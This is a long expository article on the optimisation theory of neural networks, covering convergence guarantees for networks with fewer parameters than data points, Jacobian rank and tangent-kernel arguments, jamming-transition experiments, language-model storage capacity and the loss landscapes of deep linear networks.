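# Training neural networks with fewer parameters than data points: loss landscapes and convergence guarantees

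## Parameters, data points and the meanings of "global convergence"

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training searches for parameter values that make the function reproduce a given set of examples. The best-known proofs that training succeeds apply to very large networks, which have enough parameters to reproduce every example exactly. Smaller networks generally cannot do this, and the proofs do not carry over to them.

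### The network, the loss and the places where training can stop

The simplest common design is the feedforward network. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, build it from layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of further parameters called biases, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation, to every entry. The last layer leaves out σ. A popular activation is the ReLU, σ(z) = max(z, 0). With d input numbers, one hidden layer of m neurons and a single output, the network computes

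f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ) + c.

The training data are n pairs of an input and a desired output. Under the squared loss, the training loss L is the squared distance between the network's output and the desired output, averaged over the n pairs. With the data fixed, L depends only on the weights. The population loss is the same squared distance averaged over the whole distribution the data came from.

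Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly replacing w with w − h∇L(w), where h is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the gradient on a random batch of examples, which takes less computation and is correct on average but noisy. Because of this noise, SGD with a constant step size generally ends up jittering around a minimum without settling, so Petersen and Zech's convergence theorem for SGD uses a step size that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k after k steps.

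Both methods slow down where the gradient vanishes. A weight setting with zero gradient is a stationary point, and there are several sorts. Consider a loss with a single weight,

L(w) = (w² − 1)² + 0.3w + 0.5.

The loss curve has two dips, one near w = −1.04, where the loss is 0.19, and one near w = 0.96, where it is 0.79. Both are local minima, since no nearby setting has a lower loss. Only the left one is a global minimum, meaning that no setting at all has a lower loss, so the right one is called a spurious local minimum. The top of the hill between them, near w = 0.08, is also a stationary point.

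With two or more weights, the loss can also have saddles, which are stationary points from which it rises in some directions and falls in others. The origin of u² − v² is a strict saddle because the curvature along v is negative. The origin of u² + v³ is a saddle but not a strict one, because the function falls towards negative v but has zero curvature in that direction. Near the origin of u² − v², each step of gradient descent with step size h multiplies v by 1 + 2h, so even a tiny displacement in v grows exponentially and the iterates leave. On u² + v³, each step changes v to v − 3hv², so a run that starts at a small positive v slowly approaches zero and never crosses it.

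### Unknowns against conditions

A network with d inputs, one hidden layer of m neurons and M outputs has P = m(d + 1) + M(m + 1) parameters. With two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output, it has 13 parameters, made up of six weights into the hidden layer, three hidden biases, three weights out of the hidden layer and one output bias. *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows* (2026) includes under-parameterised experiments on single-output networks with one input and ten hidden neurons (31 parameters) and with ten inputs and 32 hidden neurons (385 parameters).

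Fitting n examples exactly, with M outputs each, means solving nM equations. For the 13-parameter network, a hundred examples give 100 equations in 13 unknowns. As the weights vary, the network's outputs on the hundred inputs trace out a set of dimension at most 13 in a 100-dimensional space, and a typical list of desired outputs lies outside that set. The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of these outputs with respect to the weights, then has too few columns for full row rank, so the usual proofs fail. Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues (2025) use the older word "overdetermined" for this situation in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*.

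Comparing P with nM does not determine whether a network can fit the data perfectly. A perfect fit is possible for some data sets even when P < nM, for instance when a network of the same shape generated the target outputs. P ≥ nM does not guarantee a perfect fit either, because some parameters may be redundant. In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weight leaves the function unchanged, so three of the 13 parameters above are redundant.

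"Under-parameterised" most often means P < nM, and it has that meaning from here on. E, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning*, define it this way for a single output, as having more training examples than free parameters.

A looser usage compares the number of examples n with the hidden width m. Each neuron has about d + 1 parameters, so the number of parameters reaches n at a width of about n/(d + 1), which is far below n. E and colleagues mark both m = n/(d + 1) and m = n in their experiments. One of their networks, which they call mildly over-parametrised, has 30 hidden neurons, 19 inputs and 200 training examples. It has 600 parameters, three times the number of examples, but a theorem that requires width n does not cover it. A result for "networks narrower than the data set" may therefore well concern networks that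 can interpolate, or fit every example exactly.

"Under-parameterised" has yet another meaning in the teacher-student literature, where a student network learns to imitate the outputs of a fixed teacher network. *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?* (Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues, 2023) calls a student under-parameterised when it has fewer hidden neurons than its teacher. The paper uses the population loss on Gaussian inputs, which amounts to unlimited data, so by counting equations every student would be under-parameterised. Yet a student at least as wide as the teacher can reach zero loss by copying all the teacher's neurons and switching off the rest. With finite data, a student can instead be under-parameterised only in the teacher-student sense. For example, a student with two neurons, four inputs and no biases, as in the paper, has ten parameters.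 If it is trained on six examples from a three-neuron teacher, it is narrower than its teacher but has more parameters than equations.

### Why a straight line is no trouble

Having fewer parameters than data points does not by itself stop gradient descent from finding a global minimum. For example, no line y = ax + b passes through all four of the points (0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3). The best fit is y = 0.8x + 0.3, with an average squared error of 0.45, and gradient descent with a suitable step size finds it from every starting point. Fitting this line is a small case of network training because, as Sun (2019) points out in *Optimization for deep learning*, least squares is the training problem for a single linear neuron.

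The line can be trained to a global minimum because its loss is convex. A function is convex if the straight segment between any two points of its graph never dips below the graph, and a convex function has no spurious minima. The line's loss is also strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is at least some fixed μ > 0 in every direction. Petersen and Zech prove a standard theorem that if the curvature also never exceeds β, gradient descent with step size 1/β multiplies the squared distance to the minimiser by at most 1 − μ/β at each step. For the four points, μ is about 0.60 and β about 8.4, so this factor is about 0.93. The same argument would hold with a thousand more points, although these numbers would change.

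We also don't need to know the minimum loss of 0.45 in advance, because strong convexity implies that the loss exceeds its minimum by at most ‖∇L(w)‖²/(2μ). If the gradient has length 0.01, the loss is within 0.0001 of the minimum.

Adding a hidden layer makes the loss non-convex. Suppose that two hidden neurons fit some data better than one neuron can, and take the best weights for two. Swapping the two neurons gives a different weight setting with the same function and hence the same loss. Halfway between the two settings, both neurons have identical weights, so the network computes something that a single neuron could compute. Its loss there is higher than at either end, which cannot happen if the loss is convex.

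Non-convexity is less of a problem when the minimum loss is known to be zero, as it is when the network can interpolate the data. Training might still get stuck, but its success can be judged from the final loss. A run that ends at 0.001 is within 0.001 of the minimum loss, and a run that ends at 0.79 has failed. For an under-parameterised network with a hidden layer, the loss is non-convex and its minimum is an unknown positive number. In the one-weight example above, a run that ends in the right-hand dip finds zero gradient, positive curvature and a loss of 0.79, and no measurement at that point can show that another setting has a loss of 0.19. A low loss therefore doesn't prove that training succeeded, and a high one may only mean that the data are hard for a network of that size. Certifying the minimum in general requires searching the whole weight space, a problem that is NP-hard even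 for small networks.

### Three guarantees under one name

In classical optimisation, the "global" in "global convergence" refers to the starting point. Sriperumbudur and Lanckriet, in *On the Convergence of the Concave-Convex Procedure*, a paper on a different algorithm, give the definition that goes back to Willard Zangwill's theory of iterative methods: from any initial point, the iterates or a subsequence of them converge to a point that satisfies a necessary condition for optimality. They call the term a misnomer and stress that it does not imply reaching a global optimum. In the one-weight example, ending in either dip or on the hilltop would count.

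Even this guarantee has stronger and weaker versions, which Sun lists. A common classical statement is that every limit point of the iterates is stationary, but the iterates may have several limit points, or none. On the function e^(−w), gradient descent pushes w to infinity, and the statement holds only because there are no limit points. Sun prefers to require that the gradients tend to zero, and remarks that many practitioners find this good enough. Convergence of the loss values is nearly useless as a criterion, since any decreasing sequence that stays above zero converges.

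The proofs also need an assumption that networks violate. The textbook theorem assumes a step size below 2/β, where β bounds how fast the gradient can change anywhere in weight space. Sun notes that no such β exists for network losses. For example, a network with two weights in a chain can have the loss (1 − uv)². Its curvature in u is 2v², which grows without limit as v grows. The usual fix is to assume that the iterates stay bounded, but nobody can check this before training.

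A stronger kind of result guarantees convergence to a global minimum, but of an altered loss. *Parameter Convex Neural Networks* (2022) describes a 2017 example by Haeffele and Vidal. In that account, local descent reaches the global minimum from any initialisation if the network's output and an added penalty term scale with the weights in matching ways and the penalty controls the size of the network. The most familiar way to alter the loss is weight decay, which adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights.

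The usefulness of such a guarantee depends on how far the altered minimum lies from the original one. Adding the penalty 3w² to the one-weight loss makes it convex, which removes the spurious minimum, and gradient descent with a small enough step then finds the unique minimum from any starting point. That minimum lies near w = −0.14, where the original loss is 1.42, considerably higher than the 0.79 at the spurious minimum. A weaker penalty would distort the loss less, but below 2w² the sum is no longer convex everywhere and the easy proof fails. This example is exaggerated, and real theorems may achieve a better trade-off, but the size of the penalty is still the first thing to check in them.

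The strongest meaning is convergence to a global minimum of the training loss. The standard example is a theorem by Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*. If a ReLU network with one hidden layer is wide enough and no two inputs are parallel, then with high probability gradient descent from a random start converges to a global optimum of the squared loss, and the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. The theorem doesn't cover every starting point, so "global" refers only to the endpoint. *Block Coordinate Descent for Neural Networks Provably Finds Global Minima* (2025) uses the phrase in the same way. In Zangwill's sense, "global" refers to the starting point instead.

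None of these guarantees need come with a useful time bound. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026) summarises known results for very wide networks with one hidden layer, which show that if the initial neurons cover the parameter space densely enough, continuous-time gradient descent can converge only to global minimisers. These results leave open whether it converges and how fast. E and colleagues show that convergence can be very slow in the infinitely wide limit. For inputs of dimension d, there is a bounded target function, with slope at most 1, for which the population loss has no bound of the form C/t^γ with γ above 4/(d − 2), where t is training time. At d = 102, 4/(d − 2) is 0.04. Even if the loss did fall as fast as t^(−0.04), halving it would take about 33 million times as long as the training up to that point.

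## A network grown past the number of data points

A ReLU network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output has 13 parameters, too few to fit 100 typical examples. Widening its hidden layer to m neurons gives it 4m + 1 parameters, which passes 100 at m = 25. At some width beyond that, a perfect fit exists for almost any targets. Convergence proofs also become possible as the network widens, although many need vastly more than 25 neurons. Both changes come from how widening affects the network's Jacobian.

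### Full rank rules out bad stationary points

Put all the errors, output minus target, into one long vector r with nM entries. The squared training loss is then L = ‖r‖²/n, and the chain rule gives

∇L = (2/n) Jᵀr,

where the Jacobian J has one row for each of the nM outputs and one column for each of the P parameters. At a stationary point Jᵀr = 0, so the rows of J, each multiplied by its error, add up to zero. If the rows are linearly independent, which means that J has rank nM, this can happen only when every multiplier is zero. Every error is then zero and the network fits the data exactly. The argument needs no convexity. Whatever the landscape looks like elsewhere, a stationary point with a full-rank Jacobian is a global minimum.

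When P is below nM, J has too few columns to have rank nM. At every weight setting, the gradient is therefore zero for a space of error vectors of dimension at least nM − P. With 13 parameters and 100 examples, that dimension is at least 87. Training can stop with non-zero error at any weights where the actual error vector lies in this space. The stopping point may still be the global minimum, as it is for the straight line fitted to four points, but that follows from convexity rather than the rank argument.

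Even a single neuron with two parameters and three data points can have a local minimum with a higher loss than the global one. Let the neuron compute (ux + v)², and let the targets at x = −1, 0 and 1 be 1, 2 and 1. The neuron's graph cannot curve downward as the targets do, so no choice of u and v fits all three. The best choice is u = 0 and v = 1.155, where all three outputs are 1.33 and the loss is 0.22. The point u = 1, v = 0 is also stationary. Its outputs are 1, 0 and 1, so the two outer errors are zero. The middle error is −2, but the middle row of J is zero because the output at x = 0 is v², whose slope is zero at v = 0. The loss there is 1.33, six times the minimum, and the curvature is positive in every direction, so gradient descent that starts nearby never leaves.

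As u and v vary, the three outputs trace a curved surface in three-dimensional space, and training searches for the point on it nearest the target (1, 2, 1). The condition Jᵀr = 0 means the error vector is perpendicular to the surface. For a linear model, the surface is flat and only one of its points meets this condition, but a curved surface can have several, at different distances from the target.

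Dropping the data point at x = 1 leaves two equations for two parameters. J becomes a square matrix with determinant −4v(v − u), so it has full rank except on the lines v = 0 and v = u. Every stationary point off these lines fits both remaining examples. The point u = 1, v = 0 is still stationary with a loss of 2, but it is now a strict saddle. The two lines have zero area, so a random starting point almost never lies on them.

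Extra parameters also change the shape of the set of minima. *The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Cooper, 2018) considers networks with smooth activations, one output and more parameters (P) than examples (n). If such a network can reach zero loss, then after an arbitrarily small change to the targets, the weights with zero loss form a smooth surface of dimension P − n. With 401 parameters and 100 examples, the surface has 301 dimensions. When P < n, the dimension P − n is negative, and no weights fit generic targets exactly. Cooper also showed that one hidden layer with n neurons is enough to fit any n examples with distinct inputs, for activations that are zero on negative numbers and increase on positive ones.

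Having P ≥ nM does not guarantee full rank. Because ReLU neurons can be rescaled, the network with two inputs has at most 3m + 1 useful directions, so 25 neurons give at most 76 and reaching 100 takes 33 neurons. Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018), in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, measured the number of useful directions in a well-initialised ReLU network with three hidden layers and found that this rescaling accounted for all the missing directions. Networks with polynomial activations can lose many more. A sum of squared neurons aⱼ(wⱼ·x)² is a quadratic form in x, which has only d(d + 1)/2 coefficients for d inputs. With two inputs and no biases, a million such neurons can fit no more than three generic examples.

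### Keeping the Jacobian well conditioned

Full rank at a stationary point does not tell us whether or how fast training gets there. For that, the proofs use the matrix K = JJᵀ, the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. Its entry for two examples is the inner product of their gradients, so it measures how much a small step on one example changes the output on the other. The smallest eigenvalue λ of K is positive exactly when J has rank nM, and it bounds the gradient from below:

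‖∇L‖² = (4/n²) rᵀKr ≥ (4λ/n) L.

An inequality of this form is called a Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality. Under gradient flow, the continuous-time version of gradient descent, the loss falls at the rate ‖∇L‖². So if λ stays above a fixed positive value λ₀, the loss shrinks at least as fast as e^(−4λ₀t/n). However, J changes as the weights move, so λ may shrink during training.

The usual proof closes this gap by showing that a short path and a large λ maintain each other. The PL inequality also limits how far the weights can travel, since their whole path has length at most √(nL(0)/λ). Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, prove that for a randomly initialised network without extra scaling factors, λ grows at least in proportion to the width m. The path therefore shortens like 1/√m. A short path spread over many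 neurons hardly changes J, so λ stays close to its initial value, which keeps the path short. The drawback is that the network behaves almost like a linear model around its random starting point, and its hidden neurons learn very little.

The width a proof requires depends on how carefully it tracks these changes. Du and colleagues needed a width of order n⁶ for one hidden layer, which for 100 examples is a trillion neurons, ignoring constants. A table in *Gradient Flow Convergence Guarantee for General Neural Network Architectures* (Jakhmola, 2025) lists n⁴ for a companion result on deep networks. In 2019 Allen-Zhu, Li and Song covered deep ReLU networks with a width polynomial in n and the depth, provided no two inputs are too close together. In 2020 Nguyen and Mondelli needed only one layer to have width about n.

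*Mildly Overparametrized Neural Nets can Memorize Training Data Efficiently* (2019) brought the total parameter count down to order n. With square activations, d inputs and at most d(d + 1)/2 examples in general position, gradient descent with small random perturbations can fit any targets using 2d + 2 hidden neurons. With 100 inputs, 202 neurons can fit 5,050 examples using 20,200 hidden weights, or four per example. A three-layer version with other polynomial activations handles more examples with layers of width about √n. In 2022, Bombari, Amani and Mondelli showed that the tangent kernel stays well conditioned in deep networks with about n parameters, up to logarithmic factors, so layers can again be as narrow as about √n. K is singular with fewer than n parameters, so the order of n cannot be improved.

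### Claims for networks at the threshold

Jakhmola claims to reach the exact threshold, which earlier results had not. The theorem applies to networks built from polynomial layers and piecewise polynomial activations such as the leaky ReLU, which replaces the flat half of the ReLU with a gentle slope. If P ≥ nM and the initial weights and inputs come from continuous distributions, then with probability one gradient flow shrinks the error exponentially. The rate is the smallest eigenvalue of K during training from time 0 to T. According to the proof, K is singular only on a set of weights with zero volume, and the flow almost surely avoids this set at any given time.

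The theorem's inequality does not imply convergence to a global minimum, because the rate may depend on T. Consider the one-parameter model f(x) = w³x with a single example, x = 1 and target −1. It belongs to Jakhmola's class, with P = nM = 1. From any positive w, gradient flow lowers w towards zero but never reaches it. K = 9w⁴ is therefore positive at every finite time, and on every finite interval [0, T] the loss obeys the exponential bound with some positive rate. But the rate shrinks to zero as T grows, and the loss (w³ + 1)² tends to 1. The model therefore never comes near a fit from half of all starting points.

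The proof also assumes that the relevant determinants are not identically zero, but sometimes they are. A leaky ReLU network with two inputs and three neurons has 13 parameters, but at most ten independent directions in parameter space change its output, so on 13 examples K is singular at every weight setting. The extension to the ordinary ReLU compares two kernels entry by entry and concludes that one is larger as a quadratic form. This inference fails even for 2 × 2 matrices. The matrix with four ones is at least as large as the identity in every entry, but at the vector (1, −1) its quadratic form is 0, while that of the identity is 2.

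Jakhmola's experiments don't settle the matter either. Fully connected networks with about 30,000 to 200,000 parameters were trained to fit 1,000 random examples with 50 outputs each, or 50,000 equations. The loss curves came closer to exponential decay as the networks grew, but over 10,000 steps with a tiny step size, a constant decay rate and a slowly falling one look much alike.

*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures Beyond the NTK Regime* (Wang, 2026) studies ordinary gradient descent on the squared loss for a broad family of architectures, including transformers. The activations must be analytic, which admits tanh and GELU but not ReLU, and in the worked examples one layer near the output must be wider than nM. For almost every starting point and all but finitely many step sizes up to a limit, the paper guarantees only that descent gets close to a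 stationary point, in the sense that the gradient falls below a chosen tolerance. Wang allows that the constant in the PL inequality may shrink during training, in which case the loss may fall only polynomially.

In a second theorem, Wang proves that outside a "bad" set of weights with zero volume, every stationary point of the loss is a global minimum. Wang warns that the two theorems together do not imply that descent finds a global minimum, because descent may avoid the bad set at every step and still approach a stationary point inside it. For the model w³x, the bad set is the single point w = 0, and descent from every positive starting point leads there. Nobody has shown how often this happens in the networks that Wang's theorem covers.

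Tsipory and colleagues prove a guarantee about the loss value for Langevin dynamics, which is gradient flow with continuous Gaussian noise, combined with a small weight decay. A larger inverse temperature β means weaker noise. The network has a single output, a fixed depth and smooth activations, the last of them bounded, and the input vectors have equal length. The proof relies on the noise through an inequality related to the second law of thermodynamics, which bounds the probability of an event at any time during training in terms of its probability at initialisation. A nearly singular Jacobian is extremely unlikely at initialisation in a wide network, so it stays unlikely throughout training, even if the weights move far. In experiments with a one-hidden-layer network, the Jacobian turned well away from its initial direction.

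The expected loss then falls exponentially to a floor. For one hidden layer without extra scaling factors, the floor is roughly

β exp(−cm/(βn ln n)) + n/β

for some constant c. To push the second term below a target g, β must be at least about n/g. To make the first term small, m must exceed βn by a logarithmic factor. Together these conditions require a width of order n²/g, up to logarithms. For 100 examples and a target loss of 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, β is 10,000 and the network needs a million neurons. Deep networks need a width of about n³.

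The noise removes the requirement that the weights stay near their starting point, but it does not allow a smaller network, since proofs without noise need only about n^(5/3) for shallow networks and n² for deep ones. Tsipory and colleagues also argue that β can't be much smaller than n in any such theorem. A smaller β means more noise, and the training loss would then have to be close to the loss on new data. A network that fitted random labels would therefore also predict them on new data, which is impossible. For shallow networks, switching the noise off late in training brings the loss to zero with high probability. At small widths, Langevin noise can still give guarantees, but they rely on strong weight decay.

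### Where gradient descent stops reaching zero loss

The theorems give sufficient sizes, and the sizes that work in practice are much smaller. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2018), in *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, searched for the boundary by experiment. They are physicists, and they took their model from packings of grains. Loosely packed grains can avoid touching one another, but above a critical density they jam. In their comparison, weights play the role of grain positions and training examples the role of contacts to avoid. (In their papers N is the number of parameters and P the number of examples.)

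They generated random points on a sphere, labelled each +1 or −1 at random, and trained fully connected ReLU networks with about 8,000 parameters and depths of 2, 3 and 5. The loss was a squared hinge, which is positive for an example only if the output fails to have the right sign with a margin of ½. They used the Adam optimiser on the full data set for 10 million steps. The loss reached zero below 2.8 examples per parameter and stayed positive above 2.9. Between these values, the runs had not settled by the end of training. The two thresholds correspond to P/n of about 0.36 and 0.345. Depth made no visible difference.

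So a network with about a third as many parameters as examples could reach zero loss, because the hinge loss imposes inequalities rather than equations. An example that already has the right sign and margin places no condition on the weights. Just above the transition, there were about 0.75 unsatisfied examples per parameter, or some 6,000 out of 23,000, and only these contributed to the gradient. Under the squared loss with real-valued targets, every example would count, and reaching zero loss for generic targets would require at least one parameter per equation.

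Geiger and colleagues also explain why training does not get stuck in large networks, using a curvature argument that does not need a full-rank Jacobian. The matrix of second derivatives of the loss is a sum of two parts. The first comes from the gradients of the unsatisfied examples, has no negative eigenvalues, and has rank at most the number of those examples. The second comes from the curvature of the network's output, and a fixed fraction C₀ of its eigenvalues is negative. At a local minimum of a smooth loss, the first part has to cancel all the negative directions of the second, which takes at least C₀P unsatisfied examples. If n < C₀P, there are too few examples, so no local minimum with positive loss can exist.

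For tanh networks, the measured C₀ is about 0.43, which rules out such minima above about 2.3 parameters per example. For the ReLU, C₀ is ½, but kinks in the loss can hold the weights in place along another 21 to 25 per cent of directions, which weakens the bound to four parameters per example. The bound is not a theorem, because it assumes that the second part has few eigenvalues near zero, and the value ½ rests on a non-rigorous calculation and on measurements. It is also loose, since the networks in the experiment reached zero loss with less than a tenth as many parameters as it requires.

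The exact position of the boundary depends on how the network is trained. Under the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification, shorter training moved the boundary to larger networks. With many examples and few training steps, no network fit the data perfectly, whatever its size. Changing the optimiser, the batch size or the step-size schedule also shifted the boundary slightly. Geiger and colleagues take this dependence as a sign that the smaller networks end in local minima that are not global, since the global minimum would not depend on the optimiser.

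Their tanh run supports the first half of that reading. With 2,232 parameters and 11,000 random examples, only 11 slightly negative curvature directions remained after 10 million steps, and 6 after 100 million, so training had come very close to a local minimum. The run could not show whether a better one existed elsewhere.

A network needs fewer parameters to fit structured data than random labels, because one rule can fit many structured examples at once and no such rule exists for random labels. Geiger and colleagues repeated the experiment on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They reduced each image to ten numbers and trained networks to tell odd digits from even ones. The smallest network that fitted all the images was much smaller than for random data, and its size grew more slowly than the number of images. They could not tell whether it would level off.

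The boundary is also visible in the test error. Spigler and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on MNIST subsets and varied the networks' size. As the networks grew, the test error fell, rose to a sharp peak at the boundary, then fell slowly. Stopping training early removed the peak. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) derives a formula for the boundary in networks with square activations and noisy labels. The boundary is the largest number of examples these networks can fit exactly, and it appears to coincide with the peak in test error. When there are more examples than this, the loss has a single global minimum.

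Later measurements mostly find a lower capacity than 2.8 examples per parameter. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025) uses a model that is linear in its parameters. Its training error on 100 examples drops to zero once it has more than 100 parameters, as the rank argument predicts. *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) tested ordinary image and table classifiers. The researchers trained each network on a small sample, and if it reached 100 per cent training accuracy, they retrained it from scratch on a larger sample, until it failed on four random seeds. They also checked that each run had ended at a minimum, with a small gradient, a stable loss and no negative curvature.

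Networks trained with standard optimisers typically fitted far fewer examples than they had parameters, though the number they could fit grew roughly in proportion to the parameter count. Convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights across an image, fitted more examples than they had parameters when the images were correctly labelled, but not when the labels were random. SGD fitted more data than full-batch gradient descent.

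It isn't clear why these capacities are so much lower than those in the jamming experiments. Part of the reason may be that most of the tasks had ten or more classes, so each example imposed more than one condition. Converting image tasks to two classes did raise the capacity. But with random labels, more classes made fitting easier, which this explanation does not predict. The two studies also differ in their inputs, architectures and training length.

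### Language models

By this count, large language models are heavily under-parameterised. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 1.04 trillion parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 15 tokens per parameter, according to its July 2025 technical report. Alibaba's Qwen3 models were trained on 36 trillion tokens, according to their May 2025 report. That is about 150 tokens per parameter for the largest model, which has 235 billion parameters, and 60,000 for the smallest, which has 0.6 billion.

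These ratios understate the gap. For each token, the model outputs a score for every entry in its vocabulary, so nM is more than 100,000 times the token count. Zero loss would be impossible for a model of any size, because the same opening words continue differently in different documents. No theorem that relies on a full-rank Jacobian applies to this kind of training.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) measured the storage capacity of language models more directly, by training GPT-type models on random bit strings. Random strings contain no pattern to learn, so a model must have memorised whatever it can predict about them. Models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters had a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

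If that figure holds for Kimi K2, which is far larger and has a different design, its parameters could store about 3.7 trillion bits, or 0.24 bits for each training token. Claude Shannon estimated from experiments that printed English carries roughly one bit of information per letter, which is about four bits per token. The model could therefore memorise only a small part of its training text word for word.

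A random label of +1 or −1 carries one bit, so the jamming result of 2.8 random labels per parameter means that the network stores 2.8 bits per parameter. This is close to the figure for language models, although the networks, data and training methods were different.

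## Deep linear networks: saddles without bad local minima

A feedforward network without its activation functions is a deep linear network,

f(x) = W_N ⋯ W₂W₁x,

where each W is the weight matrix of one layer. The matrices multiply out to a single matrix W, so with d inputs and M outputs the network computes a linear map with dM coefficients, however many weights its layers hold. Even a million weights can't fit generic targets on more than d examples, so the full-rank Jacobian argument fails at any size. Under the squared loss there are nevertheless no spurious local minima, for any data set, any depth and any widths.

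### A linear function with a non-convex loss

Take the four points from the straight-line example, drop the intercept, and replace the slope by a product of two weights, so that f(x) = w₁w₂x. The average squared error is 3.5(w₁w₂ − 0.93)² + 0.48. More points would only change the three numbers. Apart from the constant and a rescaling, the problem is therefore

L(w₁, w₂) = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)².

This loss is convex in the slope w₁w₂ but not jointly in the two weights, since it is zero at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but ½ halfway between them. Its global minima form two separate curves, as they do in a plot of a similar loss in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020).

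For matrices, the lowest possible loss depends on r, the width of the narrowest layer (input and output included), because the product W cannot have rank above r. *Training Under Challenge* (2026) gives this minimum as the error of ordinary least squares plus the sum of the squares of all but the r largest singular values of the fitted outputs. Singular values measure the strengths of the independent components that make up a matrix. Suppose the inputs are whitened, meaning uncorrelated and of unit size, and the best 4 × 4 matrix has singular values 4, 3, 2 and 1. A network with a hidden layer of two neurons can keep only two of these components, so its minimum average loss is the least-squares error plus 2² + 1² = 5. Researchers can therefore compute a linear network's global minimum without training and compare the loss of a finished run with it.

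### The theorems and their conditions

*Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (Baldi and Hornik, 1989) analyzes linear networks with one hidden layer under the squared loss. It assumes that the input covariance is invertible and that the covariance of the fitted outputs has distinct positive eigenvalues. Each full-rank stationary point then corresponds to a choice of which principal components of the fitted outputs to keep. In the example, there are six ways to keep two of the four components. Keeping the two with the largest eigenvalues gives the global minimum, where the loss exceeds the least-squares error by 5. The other five choices have excesses from 10 to 25 and are saddles, as are all stationary points of lower rank.

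The other choices are saddles because a small rotation can lower the loss. Suppose the network keeps a component of strength 2 and leaves out one of strength 3. Turning the kept direction by an angle θ towards the missing one lowers the loss by (3² − 2²) sin²θ. The loss falls even for arbitrarily small nonzero θ, so the point is not a local minimum.

Baldi and Hornik conjectured that the same holds at any depth. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved for the squared loss and arbitrary widths that every local minimum is global and every other stationary point is a saddle. The theorem assumes that XXᵀ and XYᵀ have full rank (X and Y hold the inputs and targets), that the output dimension is at most the input dimension, and that the covariance of the fitted outputs has distinct eigenvalues. XXᵀ can have full rank only if there are at least as many examples as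 input dimensions, so the theorem suits the data-rich case.

Laurent and von Brecht (2017), in *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss*, dropped all conditions on the data and allowed any convex differentiable loss, but they required the narrowest layer to be the input or the output. They show that the result can fail without differentiability, using a two-layer network with one input and two outputs p and q, trained on the convex loss |p| + max(1 − q, 0) − 1. With first weight 0 and second-layer weights (1, 0), the loss is 0. Changing the first weight to a small w raises the loss by about |w| through p and lowers it by at most a small fraction of |w| through q, so this is a local minimum. The global minimum is −1.

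Zhang (2020), in *Depth creates no more spurious local minima*, removed the remaining conditions for the squared loss, leaving no assumptions on the data or the widths.

### From many layers to two

Zhang's proof splits the network at its narrowest layer and writes W = AB, where A is the product of the matrices above the split and B is the product of those below. Baldi had already sketched this idea in *Linear Learning*, arguing that any A and B of rank at most r factor into layers, so the deep network and the two-layer network should have the same local minima. The sketch leaves a gap because a local minimum is defined by comparison with nearby points, and a small change in a product sometimes requires a large change in its factors. For instance, diag(1, 0) times diag(0, 1) is the zero matrix, but no small changes to these two factors give a product with zeros on the diagonal and a small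 δ in both off-diagonal entries.

Zhang closes the gap with a perturbation argument from Laurent and von Brecht. The argument starts at a local minimum over the layers, with the loss written as a convex function ℓ(W) of the product W of their weight matrices.

1. If A or B has rank below r, some signals inside the network are always zero or never reach the output. Certain small changes to the layers then leave W untouched. Each changed setting has the same loss and is also a local minimum, so its gradient is zero too.
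2. Comparing the zero-gradient equations of all these settings forces ∇ℓ(W) = 0. Since ℓ is convex, W is then a global minimum.
3. Otherwise A and B both have rank r. In that case a small change to the top layer alone can produce any small change in A, and a small change to the bottom layer alone can produce any small change in B. The pair (A, B) is therefore a local minimum of the two-layer network.
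4. Under the squared loss, every local minimum of a two-layer linear network is global.

The argument uses the data only through ℓ, so their number never enters.

### Strict and flat saddles

The theorems rule out bad local minima, but training can also stall at saddles. At the origin of ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² the gradient is zero and the loss is ½. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has zeros on its diagonal and −1 off the diagonal. Its eigenvalues are +1 along (1, −1) and −1 along (1, 1), and the negative eigenvalue makes the saddle strict. Gradient flow ends at the origin only if it starts on the line w₂ = −w₁, and a random starting point is almost never on that line.

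A third layer changes this. Expanding the loss gives

½(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)² = ½ − w₁w₂w₃ + ½(w₁w₂w₃)².

The loss has no quadratic term, so its Hessian at the origin is zero. The loss still falls along (1, 1, 1), but only as the cube of the distance from the origin. If all weights start at 0.001, gradient flow takes about 998 units of time to bring them to 0.5, compared with 6.4 for two layers. If all three start at −0.001, they never cross zero, as on u² + v³. General theorems about escaping saddles rely on negative curvature, so they don't apply here.

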